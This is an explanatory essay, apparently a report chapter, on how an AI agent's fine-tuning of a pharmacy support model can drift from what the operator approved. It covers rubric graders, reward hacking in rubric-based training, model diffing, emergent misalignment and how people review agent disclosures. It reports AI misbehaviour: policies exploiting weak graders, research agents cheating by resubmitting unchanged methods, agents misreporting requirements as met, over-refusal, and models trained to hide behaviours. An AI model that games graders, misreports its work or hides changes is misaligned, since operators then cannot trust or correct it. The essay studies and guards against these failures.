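And here is how they score two answers to the customer who wants wine with an opioid painkiller:

| Answer | Rubric 1 | Rubric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Please don't. Together they can stop your breathing." | (5 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 1.0 | (4 + 3 + 0) / 10 = 0.7 |
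| "Best to skip the wine until you've finished the tablets." | (0 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5 | (4 + 3 + 3) / 10 = 1.0 |

Rubric 2 gives no credit for naming the harm, though it doesn't look careless, since its heaviest criterion is about safety. The grader also counted "stop your breathing" as alarming language. A more lenient grader would have scored both answers 1.0, so training would not have favored keeping the warning.

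Mahmoud and colleagues use a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose the support model writes eight answers about the wine, and four name the danger. Under rubric 2 the average is 0.85, so training pushes the model away from those four. The method normally divides each answer's distance from the average by the spread of the scores, so even a small difference in score can have a large effect on training. Fewer answers name the danger in the next round. Once none do, they all score 1.0, and nothing in the reward brings the warning back.

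The score's other uses have the same result. A filter with a cutoff of 0.8 would delete the answer the head of support chose and keep the one she rejected. Rubric 2 would also favour a checkpoint that omits more warnings. The agent would train a model for reading B despite the specification she approved.

An agent could easily leave out the criterion that matters when it writes a rubric. *RubricBench* (2026) compares rubrics written by models with rubrics written by people. The best method recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, probably because it started from broad criteria that people had chosen. In one example, the model accepted an answer that people had rejected. The human rubric required an admission that the request wasn't feasible, while the model's rubric checked for things like particular software libraries.

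### Trade-offs that the rubric doesn't settle

A rubric can list the right criteria without specifying how much each one counts. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes two answers to a question about getting to campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other recommends a single option in 12 words or fewer. Either answer can win by 0.70 to 0.30, depending on which pair of criteria has more weight.

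To test what graders do in such cases, Pan and colleagues told six open models which answer was better on each criterion. The researchers instructed them to call the comparison undecided if each answer was better on at least one criterion, and not to count criteria. The models still picked a winner in 9–81% of 1,345 such conflicts. In 577 cases, a model picked the same answer after the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, and it was always the answer that was better on more criteria.

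These models ran without a reasoning mode. Models that ran with one made only two such errors in 9,720 judgements, but reasoning can't supply a rule for trade-offs that the rubric omits. Pan and colleagues gave GPT-6.1-sol real answers without such a rule, and in 29.8% of 400 conflicts it chose a winner without stating the assumption it had made.

The pharmacy's specification settles trade-offs by giving rule 1 priority over rules 2 and 3. Even rubric 1 departs slightly from this order, because it scores a long lecture that names the harm at 0.5, the same as a short, polite answer that leaves the harm out. Raising the first weight from 5 to 6 would fix this.

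### Wording, order and the choice of grader

Scores can also change when the rubric's meaning stays the same. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) compares an original rubric with a version that reverses the order of the criteria and a version that rewords them. Scores tended to shift more for methods that relied directly on the rubric's text than for a method that first turned it into a fixed scoring specification. The difference was smaller for simple rubrics. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions tend to make scores steadier across prompts.

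Across six graders and four datasets, *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a score's position in the list of options affected how often graders chose it, and that the order of the criteria also had an effect. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) found that order bias in comparisons of two texts varied by model: one favoured the second text on all three tasks, another had almost no preference, and a third changed direction between tasks. All of them leaned towards a text if the prompt mentioned that readers had endorsed it. The pharmacy's agent could accidentally bias a grader in the same way by labelling its own rewrites "improved answer".

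The same work found that changing the score format shifted the scores overall but mostly preserved their ranking. This matters more for a filter than for reinforcement learning, since a filter with a cutoff of 0.8 will keep fewer examples if every score drops by 0.1.

The choice of grader can matter even more. Mahmoud and colleagues had several models apply the same rubrics to the same medical answers, then compared their verdicts with the majority view of three frontier models. GPT-5 agreed on 92.6% of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 82.9% and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 61.9%. Nearly all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's errors were too generous. A new version of the same grader can also change the verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that the size and direction of the change differed between proposals and code reviews, and that switching to another model family was at least as disruptive.

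### What happens when training exploits the grader

A grader's mistakes matter more in reinforcement learning than in a one-off evaluation, because training rewards whatever the grader wrongly credits. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. In reward hacking, training increases the bias while true quality stays flat or falls.

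Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the grader had newly credited but that all three frontier models rejected.

| Grader used in training | Rejected credits, medicine | Rejected credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
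| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak grader, the medical model's score peaked at step 200 on HealthBench, a separate test of health advice. By step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain, but the training reward did not show the decline.

In about a third of the cases where the grader wrongly gave credit (34.6%), the answer had left something unstated and the grader treated it as stated. In the pharmacy example, a weak grader using rubric 1 could reason that "Best to skip the wine" implies a harm and give full marks. Training could then remove the warnings even though the approved rule appears word for word in the grader prompt.

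A strong grader doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. Even with the strong grader, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without a rubric preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The judges without a rubric are also language models, so their preference doesn't prove that the original model was better. But it would be a good reason for an operator to read some answers.

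*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a check that an agent could adopt. Every 20 training steps, a stronger grader from another model family scores the same answers as the training grader. If one grader always scores slightly too high, the gap between their scores stays constant, so a growing gap suggests that the model is learning to score well with the training grader specifically.

### People revise their criteria as they grade

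The head of support's own standard may also change. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool to build graders for lists of names that a model had extracted from tweets. The tool suggests criteria, writes a grader for each and keeps the graders that best match the user's verdicts.

People need criteria to grade outputs, but they find out what their criteria are by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Two participants in their study began by failing any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more lists, they wanted to accept those in which most entries were proper nouns. Others thought of new criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes. One participant twice failed an output just to be consistent with earlier grades.

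The participants also disagreed about what a shared criterion meant. Two wanted no hashtags, and both got a grader that looked for the "#" character. This suited the one who wanted "#Nike" to appear as "Nike", but not the one who wanted the whole hashtag left out.

One short study of nine people can't show how common the problem is, but later work addresses it. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had people rate research ideas in two waves, including some control ideas to measure how far their standards had moved. One correction subtracts each person's change on the control ideas from their second set of ratings. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) makes the related point that an item can have several correct ratings, depending on how the rater interprets the instructions.

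The pharmacy's agent could therefore ask the head of support to grade 20 answers before it finalises the rubric, then show her five of them again at the end. If she fails an answer she passed the first time, the agent should ask what changed and update both the specification and the rubric.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Agents can do impressive work when people have already chosen the measures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. Each team worked on one behaviour for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received its scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. They never saw the test questions.

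| Failure | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert steps for needless advantage |
| Deception | Stating a known falsehood under pressure |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the source doesn't support |
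| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information wrongly |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a measure instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing |

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents hadn't worked on. Twenty-eight researchers with AI safety experience submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

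Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals. Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

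The result depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When a team worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, it closed 70.9% of the gap there, but only 2.0% on one related benchmark and −11.9% on another, where the model got worse. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while acceptable methods closed 28.6%. Only a separate check on refusals kept the over-refusing methods from ranking first, and a pharmacy agent that scored only preachiness would have no such check.

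Using several benchmarks worked much better, and the gains carried over to Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations. But the highest-scoring deception method did no better in Petri than one from the middle of the ranking. For all ten failures, the winning methods also lowered the instruction-following score, though never by enough to fail the capability check.

The human researchers had made the main interpretation choices before the agents started. For example, "deception" could include lying when a user asks for a lie, but the researchers counted only lying under pressure. They also read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark to confirm that it measured the intended behaviour. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version, described the test as "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human". The later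 version refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because language models grade some of them.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on tasks that people can't easily judge, an agent's results may look convincing but contain errors that nobody notices. Chen and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to such tasks. The pharmacy's goal is somewhere between easy and hard to judge, because the head of support can judge an answer but has no benchmark for "responsible".

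### Letting the operator check the grader

The agent should publish every grader prompt in full. *Who Drifted* (2026) contains two prompts that use the same model and the same scale from 0 to 4, but the second includes instructions to penalise every error and choose the lower score when in doubt. Reporting only that "a model scored each answer from 0 to 4" would not distinguish them. The agent should give each score a version number that identifies the prompt, weights, cutoff, order of criteria and model. It should also rescore a fixed set of answers periodically, since a model behind a company's API can change even if its version name doesn't.

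Chen and colleagues enforced a similar rule. Each agent described its method before training, and a monitor rejected the description if it left out an important detail or didn't match the code. A second monitor later found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which is another reason to log every attempt.

Some of the noise is easy to reduce. The grader can judge one criterion at a time, so that its score on one doesn't affect its score on the next, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main tests. *Autorubric* (2026) also shuffles the options, combines several graders and lets them answer that they can't assess a criterion. But agreement among graders isn't enough to validate them, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

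The head of support therefore needs to check some verdicts herself, starting with answers near the cutoff. With rubric 2 and a cutoff of 0.8, the answer "Please don't. Together they can stop your breathing" scores 0.7, so it would be among the first rejected answers she saw, and she would recognise it as the one she had asked for.

She should also grade a random sample without seeing the grader's verdicts. The agent can then report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

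κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of answers on which they agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them passes an answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose they both check whether 100 answers name the harm:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| Head of support passes | 84 | 4 |
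| Head of support fails | 8 | 4 |

They agree on 88 answers, so *pₒ* is 0.88. She passes 88% of the answers and the grader passes 92%, so chance alone would give *pₑ* = 0.88 × 0.92 + 0.12 × 0.08 ≈ 0.82. Kappa is only about 0.34 because, as the table shows, the grader passed eight of the 12 answers that she failed.

The agent should report the four counts as well as kappa, because kappa doesn't show which kind of mistake the grader makes. It should also repeat the check on answers from the trained model, because a grader that agreed with her at the start may do worse once training has taught the model to exploit the grader's weak points.

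Finally, the agent can score all the answers with both rubrics and list those that pass one and fail the other. If the rubrics agree on every existing answer, it can generate new cases, as Dong and colleagues did by giving a model two versions of a policy and asking for scenarios. The list could run to hundreds of answers, so the agent can group them by the criterion that caused the disagreement. One group would contain every answer that lost points for "alarming language" because it named a danger. The head of support would need to read only a few of those to see what was wrong with rubric 2.

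## Comparing the trained model with its starting point

The agent wrote the decision log, the datasheet and the grader prompts, so the same oversight can appear in all three. The head of support can check the trained model without relying on the agent's account. Suppose nobody caught the careless phrase filter, and the new model often leaves out the danger of drinking alcohol with an opioid painkiller. She can find this out by asking the old and new models the same questions. Researchers call this comparison model diffing.

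She should keep her own copy of the support model from before the job. Someone other than the agent should choose the questions and run the comparison, because otherwise the comparison becomes another part of the agent's account. Both models should be tested with the conversation template and standing instructions they would have with real customers. Without its usual instructions, one student model in the subliminal learning experiments hardly showed the trait it had picked up.

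### Putting the same questions to both models

Behavioural diffing uses only the models' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe a version that works even if both models sit behind a company's API:

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat.
2. A language model reads each pair of answers and lists the differences.
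3. A program groups similar differences into clusters.
4. A language model sums up each cluster in one sentence and names the model that shows the behaviour more.
5. A judge model checks each sentence against answers to 500 fresh prompts.

The last step produces two numbers. Out of *n* fresh prompts, let *c* be the number on which the judge sees the difference in the stated direction, and *w* the number on which it sees the opposite:

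frequency = (*c* + *w*) / *n*

accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *w*)

Kempf and colleagues tried this on a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice. One change the method detected was that the trained model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". This description was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). The method also detected that the average answer had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. If the head of support sorts such a list by frequency, she may find the most serious change near the bottom.

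It did worse on a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. It correctly reported two side effects of the training, shorter answers and more factual errors, but missed the assumption itself. Few of the WildChat prompts called for answers that would reveal the assumption, and the model never stated it.

The estimated frequencies seem reasonably trustworthy for the differences the method finds. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it estimated that the newer one used more tables on 11.4% of prompts. A direct count found tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's.

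### Questions that separate the three readings

The pharmacy can use real customer questions instead of WildChat. Since most of those don't separate the readings, the head of support also needs two extra sets, 100 questions about dangerous mixtures and 100 of the kind that the old model tends to decline. The results might look like this:

| Out of 100 answers | Old model | Expected under A | Expected under B | Expected under C | New model |
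|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the danger | 96 | Little change | Fall | Little change | 61 |
| Comments on the customer's habits | 70 | Fall | Fall | Little change | 3 |
| Declines to answer | 88 | Little change | Little change | Fall | 86 |

The new model declines about as often as the original, so the agent didn't train for reading C. It rarely lectures now, which fits both A and B. But 35 more of its answers fail to mention the danger, which moves the model part of the way from A to B. The specification she approved doesn't explain this change.

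Some differences are only chance. She can ask the old model the questions twice and see how much its results vary. If it names the danger in 96 answers the first time and 94 the second, a drop to 61 in the trained model probably isn't due to chance.

The same precaution applies to the bottom row. If she picks questions because the old model declined them once, that model will probably answer some of them on a second try. Recording it as having refused all 100 would make the new model look more willing to answer even if nothing had changed.

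The open-ended search also needs a way to filter out differences that arise by chance. Jiang and colleagues used a prompt to compare one model's answer with answers from several other models and list the properties that only that answer has. The pharmacy could adapt the prompt to compare one answer from the new model with five from the old one, which would remove many differences that come from a single unusual answer.

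### Looking inside the models

A behavioural diff can't reveal something that never shows in an answer. Researchers have therefore developed methods that compare the models' internals, which require access to the weights. These are the main ones:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | Both models and some unrelated text | Words and sample text that hint at the training data |
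| Crosscoder | Both models and a large amount of text | Features, sorted by which model uses them |
| Self-description adapter | The trained model, a question and an adapter prepared in advance | A description of the change in plain words |

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 passages of web text that had nothing to do with the training. For each of the first five token positions *j*, they took the average difference in the middle layer:

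δⱼ = average of (*h*ⱼ in the trained model − *h*ⱼ in the starting model)

Here *h*ⱼ is the activation at position *j*. The researchers then used two main methods to turn δⱼ into readable text. The first inserts δⱼ into the model's processing of a short prompt and records which words the model predicts next. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these words included "stocks" and "investments". The second, called steering, adds δⱼ to the trained model's activations while the model answers an ordinary request, which exaggerates what the model learned. When the researchers steered the same model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a pitch for high-growth shares.

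One test covered 33 models whose training was known. Depending on the type of training and the model, 20–80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training subject. An AI agent that had these clues and could put five prompts to both models identified the broad subject for 91% of the trained models. An agent without the clues identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about the same subject, the model can do better on them by always keeping that subject slightly active. Removing this part of the activation made all three models examined worse at predicting the training data, and made two of them better at predicting unrelated text.

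This limits what the pharmacy could learn. Its examples are about customers and medicines under all three readings, so the clues would probably be words like "tablet" and "pharmacist". Those words wouldn't show whether some answers include one more sentence, which is how readings A and B differ.

The traces may also be weaker after more realistic training. Adding one web passage for every ten training documents reduced them substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify more than the broad subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. But mixing in other data doesn't always remove the traces. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined models trained on synthetic documents with false facts about baking, and words such as "Cooking" were still easy to recover from the activation differences. Mixing in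 chat data made those models' activations look even less natural. An operator therefore can't count on finding traces, although an agent that tries to hide them may fail.

### Crosscoders and features that only seem new

A crosscoder is a separate network that looks for concepts in both models at once. It resembles the sparse autoencoder described earlier, which breaks a model's activity into recognisable features. The crosscoder reads the activations of both models on the same text *x* and gives each feature *j* one strength, *f*ⱼ(*x*), which is usually zero. It then rebuilds each model's activation from the active features, using a different direction *d* for each model:

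*h*(*x*) in the starting model ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*) *d*ⱼ,start + constant

*h*(*x*) in the trained model ≈ Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*) *d*ⱼ,new + constant

If *d*ⱼ,start has a length near zero and *d*ⱼ,new doesn't, the feature appears to exist only in the trained model. A score expresses this on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = ½ × (1 + (|*d*ⱼ,new| − |*d*ⱼ,start|) / max(|*d*ⱼ,new|, |*d*ⱼ,start|))

A score near 1 suggests a new feature, one near 0.5 a shared feature, and one near 0 a feature that training removed.

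Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this score can be badly misleading. The original training method, L1, penalises long directions to keep the crosscoder simple. If the starting model uses a concept only a little, the penalty can shrink the concept's direction in that model to zero, which makes the concept look new. They call this complete shrinkage. In a second error, latent decoupling, the crosscoder describes the same concept in the starting model with a different combination of features, so the trained model's feature for it wrongly looks new.

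In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the original method labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed a test of whether they were really absent from the base model. An alternative method, BatchTopK, drops the length penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features active. Most of its chat-only features passed the test, and they included features that responded to false claims by the user, questions about the model's feelings, and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

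To measure how much of the change the crosscoder had captured, the researchers put its version of the chat model's features into the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. This closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions over whole answers and 78% near the start of an answer. The part the crosscoder did not rebuild held at least as much information about whole answers as the part it captured.

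Features for refusals could help detect reading C. But Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model now uses in different situations. The pharmacy's model could already warn and lecture, so its training probably changed mostly when it does each. The published tests are also mostly on the middle layers of small models.

### Adapters that put a weight change into words

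The head of support would have an easier job if the new model could describe how it had changed. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, to make a model do this. They created 4,760 variants of one model, each with a hidden favourite topic that appeared only after a secret code. One variant, for example, talked about basketball if the user's message began with the right digits. They trained the adapter on 4,660 variants to answer "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on the other 100.

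On Qwen3-4B, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.38 for another language model that guessed the topic from the variant's answers to 20 ordinary questions. However, the adapter was almost useless for other kinds of change, scoring 1.25 when it tried to describe variants trained on news stories. An adapter trained to report the secret codes instead of the topics got none of the 100 right on any of the five models tested.

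In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a larger model and a much wider range of behaviours, and added a training stage that favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. They tested the adapter on 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a worrying behaviour. It described the behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56. An auditing agent that used the adapter succeeded in 59% of investigations, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. For a model trained to exploit the biases of a flawed grader, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 behaviours but never the goal behind them.

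The adapter from Shenoy and colleagues also often reports behaviours that the model doesn't have, usually ones from the adapter's own training. The pharmacy could run the adapter on the old model as well and ignore any claim that comes up equally often for both models, since it doesn't describe a change. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) describes an adapter that also uses the dataset the model was trained on. In the paper's tests, it detected all seven hidden behaviours and reported nonexistent ones about half as often as the adapter from Shenoy and colleagues.

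In these studies, someone had deliberately trained in the behaviour that the adapter was supposed to find. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied the harder case of side effects, using 213 fine-tuned models that others had published on Hugging Face. They first measured whether each model had become more or less willing to help with 13 kinds of harmful request. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither, and tested them on cases where both the model and the kind of request were new to the adapter.

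| Method | Correct for Qwen3-14B | Correct for Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the fine-tuned model, with no adapter | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always give the most common answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Standard adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| Adapter that processes the weight change separately | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Even the best adapter did only slightly better than always giving the same answer. Adapters did better on models or kinds of request included in their training, but an operator with a newly trained model is unlikely to have that advantage for long. For now, the pharmacy will learn more from its 200 targeted questions than from asking the model about itself.

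### Changes that nobody chose

A comparison can also reveal changes that no decision log would contain, because nobody decided to make them. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that after Llama-3.3-70B was trained on risky financial data, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7% and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. An agent could log every choice it made in such a run, including the decision to use that data, without the log showing that the model had become less honest.

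It is unclear how often this happens. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, and cases were concentrated among very large ones. Small models can also show the effect, though they may need worse training data. The Qwen model that Kempf and colleagues compared had only seven billion weights, and its makers had produced the effect in it. The rate is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the same answers can give substantially different rates under a different judge or cutoff, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. Its own benchmark compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one to help tell the two apart.

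Researchers also disagree about the cause. Some think training might strengthen an ill-intentioned character that the model can already play, some think the model might pick up the intentions that the data implies, and others attribute the effect to the training process. Without an agreed explanation, neither the agent nor the head of support can reliably predict the effect by reading the data.

The pharmacy's dataset is mostly harmless, but its filter favoured answers that leave out dangers. No published test seems to show whether a model that learns to leave out dangers would also give careless advice on other topics, such as storing chemicals. Harmless data carries some risk too, since Yoshida and colleagues cite work in which training on ordinary instruction data weakened a model's refusals. The comparison should therefore include a wide variety of questions well outside the training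 topics. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment was broad but uneven across questions, so a handful of questions could easily miss it.

Comparing earlier checkpoints with the starting model also helps. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, and stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of task performance. An agent that asks every saved checkpoint the wider questions could see when the unwanted change begins and deliver a checkpoint from before that point.

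### Matching the differences with the disclosure

The head of support now has two lists, one of the choices that the agent disclosed and one of the differences that the comparison found. Whoever runs the comparison should finish it before reading the agent's list, so as not to look only for what the agent mentioned. The two lists might match up like this:

| Change | Disclosed? | Found? | What to do |
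|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer comments on customers' habits | Yes, as rule 2 | Yes | Accept it |
| 35 more answers in 100 leave out the danger | No | Yes | Ask the agent to explain |
| Answers about parcels are less friendly | No | Yes | Ask the agent, and decide whether it matters |
| Drivers get a drowsiness warning with hay-fever tablets | Yes, in the log | No | Test it with more questions |

An undisclosed difference doesn't prove that the agent hid something. It may have overlooked a choice, as with the phrase filter, or the change may be a side effect it couldn't have foreseen. But the agent owes her an explanation either way, and the missing entry shows her where its record-keeping failed.

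If the comparison doesn't find a disclosed choice, the test may have missed its effect, which is likely if only two of the customer questions mentioned hay-fever tablets and driving. Or the choice may have had no effect, either because 180 examples were too few to change the model or because the old model already gave the warning. Twenty new questions about driving would help her tell which explanation is right. If the new model warns in 19 answers and the old one in five, the choice had an effect and the first test was too small to show it. If both warn in 19, the choice made no difference that she can see.

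A comparison can show that the parcel answers became less friendly, but not whether the operator wanted that. Some operators would welcome a brisker model, and the specification doesn't cover this, so her answer should become a new rule.

### Finding the cause

When the head of support asks why dangers are missing from the answers, the agent may look through its files and conclude that the phrase filter was the cause. That is plausible, but the agent came up with the explanation after seeing the result, and the generator prompt or the grader could have had the same effect. To test the explanation, the agent can put the 120 deleted warnings back, change nothing else, retrain from the old model and ask the 100 questions again. If the retrained model names the danger in about 96 answers, the filter was probably the cause.

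One retraining run may not be enough, because the training software randomly sets the order of the examples and, often, the initial values of any added weights. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning runs that differed only in these random choices. On its measure of the models' internal activity, the distance between two such runs was more than half the distance between a trained model and its starting point. Behaviour may vary less than internal activity, but the agent should still train two models with the filter and two without it. It already has one of the four, so the other three will take nine hours at three hours each.

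For preference training, an agent may be able to narrow the search with less work. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) takes a question that the two models answer differently and runs both answers through the starting model. It uses the difference between the average activations as a direction for the change in behaviour, then uses that direction to look for the training examples that caused the change. The agent could then remove those examples and retrain, instead of testing every decision in its log.

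None of this detects a change that the test questions never trigger. Suppose the new model gives a dangerous dose only when a customer mentions an unusual pair of medicines, which happens in one question in 10,000. A test of 500 random customer questions would very probably miss it. By the same calculation as for the training examples, she would need about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A pharmacy that gets 2,000 questions a day would get such a question about every five days.

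## What human reviewers do with disclosures

A test of 500 customer questions can easily miss a decision about one unusual pair of medicines, but the agent might record that decision in a single line of its log. The line helps only if the head of support reads it, realises that she disagrees and has the answers changed. Researchers have started to measure how well people do this when they check an agent's work. Their studies cover web searches, programming and research rather than fine-tuning, and most are small. But the participants, like the head of support, had to judge choices they hadn't made themselves.

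### An interface that lists assumptions

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. In the first study, 12 people asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed. The agent kept a record of its steps, but participants found such records long and repetitive.

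The researchers later added a checklist to the record. It lists the task's requirements, each marked as met, contradicted or unknown, and the assumptions the agent made where the instruction left something open. Clicking an item shows the step and screenshot that support it.

Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of which were wrong. They used the original interface for four answers and the checklist for the other four.

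| | Original interface | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they correctly rejected an answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy was two more correct judgements out of 48, which is not a meaningful improvement. People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the checklist, though with so few participants this could be chance. The largest effect was that the checklist made people more confident when they were wrong, which is worrying because a reviewer who feels sure has little reason to look again. The ticks may have contributed, because the researchers wrote the checklists from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly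 reported as met got a tick.

The accuracy figures probably understate the value of listing assumptions, because the test scored every answer as right or wrong. Three participants disagreed with the listed assumptions and would have changed them to suit their own standards. Three participants, including one of those, wanted to edit the requirements and assumptions and have the agent act on the changes. Half of the 12 participants said that assumptions would be more useful in their everyday work than in the study. The head of support's review is closer to that everyday work, because she is mostly looking for choices she would have made differently.

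### Choices that researchers couldn't recover

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who give agents jobs lasting from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. All 12 had trouble working out afterwards what the agent had decided and why. One found by accident that the agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another checked that the agent had followed the plan, but only later discovered an implementation error that affected the result.

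Atlas, the system they built in response, displays a run as a tree with the research goal at the root. Each node is one turn of the agent's work. Branches show which directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, along with the reasons it recorded. In the pharmacy's tree, the decision about hay-fever tablets would show reading (b), a warning only for customers who mention driving, as the pursued branch, with the two rejected readings beside it.

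Fourteen researchers each submitted two research goals, and an agent worked on each goal for about 84 minutes. The researchers then spent 20 minutes reviewing one run in Atlas and 20 minutes reviewing the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat panel and a file viewer. On average, a run produced 170 papers, findings and other items, and the agent put off 22 options and ruled out six.

The chat record in the ordinary workspace also included the abandoned directions, but participants struggled to find them there. Their median rating for how well they could follow the agent's decisions was 3.8 with the ordinary workspace and 6.0 with Atlas. All 14 preferred Atlas for this purpose. They also reported a lower workload with Atlas, with a median of 8.8 on a 20-point scale, compared with 12.0 for the ordinary workspace.

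These main outcomes are all self-reported, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show whether people check the work more accurately. The checklist study is a reason for caution, because its participants felt surer without judging much better. There is more direct evidence from a later trial, in which six of the participants used Atlas for about a week. One of them had understood from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to get the intended dataset.

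### What an approval is worth

One of the 12 people Suh and colleagues interviewed said they followed the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it listed its options with reasons. That could be sensible, since the agent may have been right at least that often. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the approvals protected anyone.

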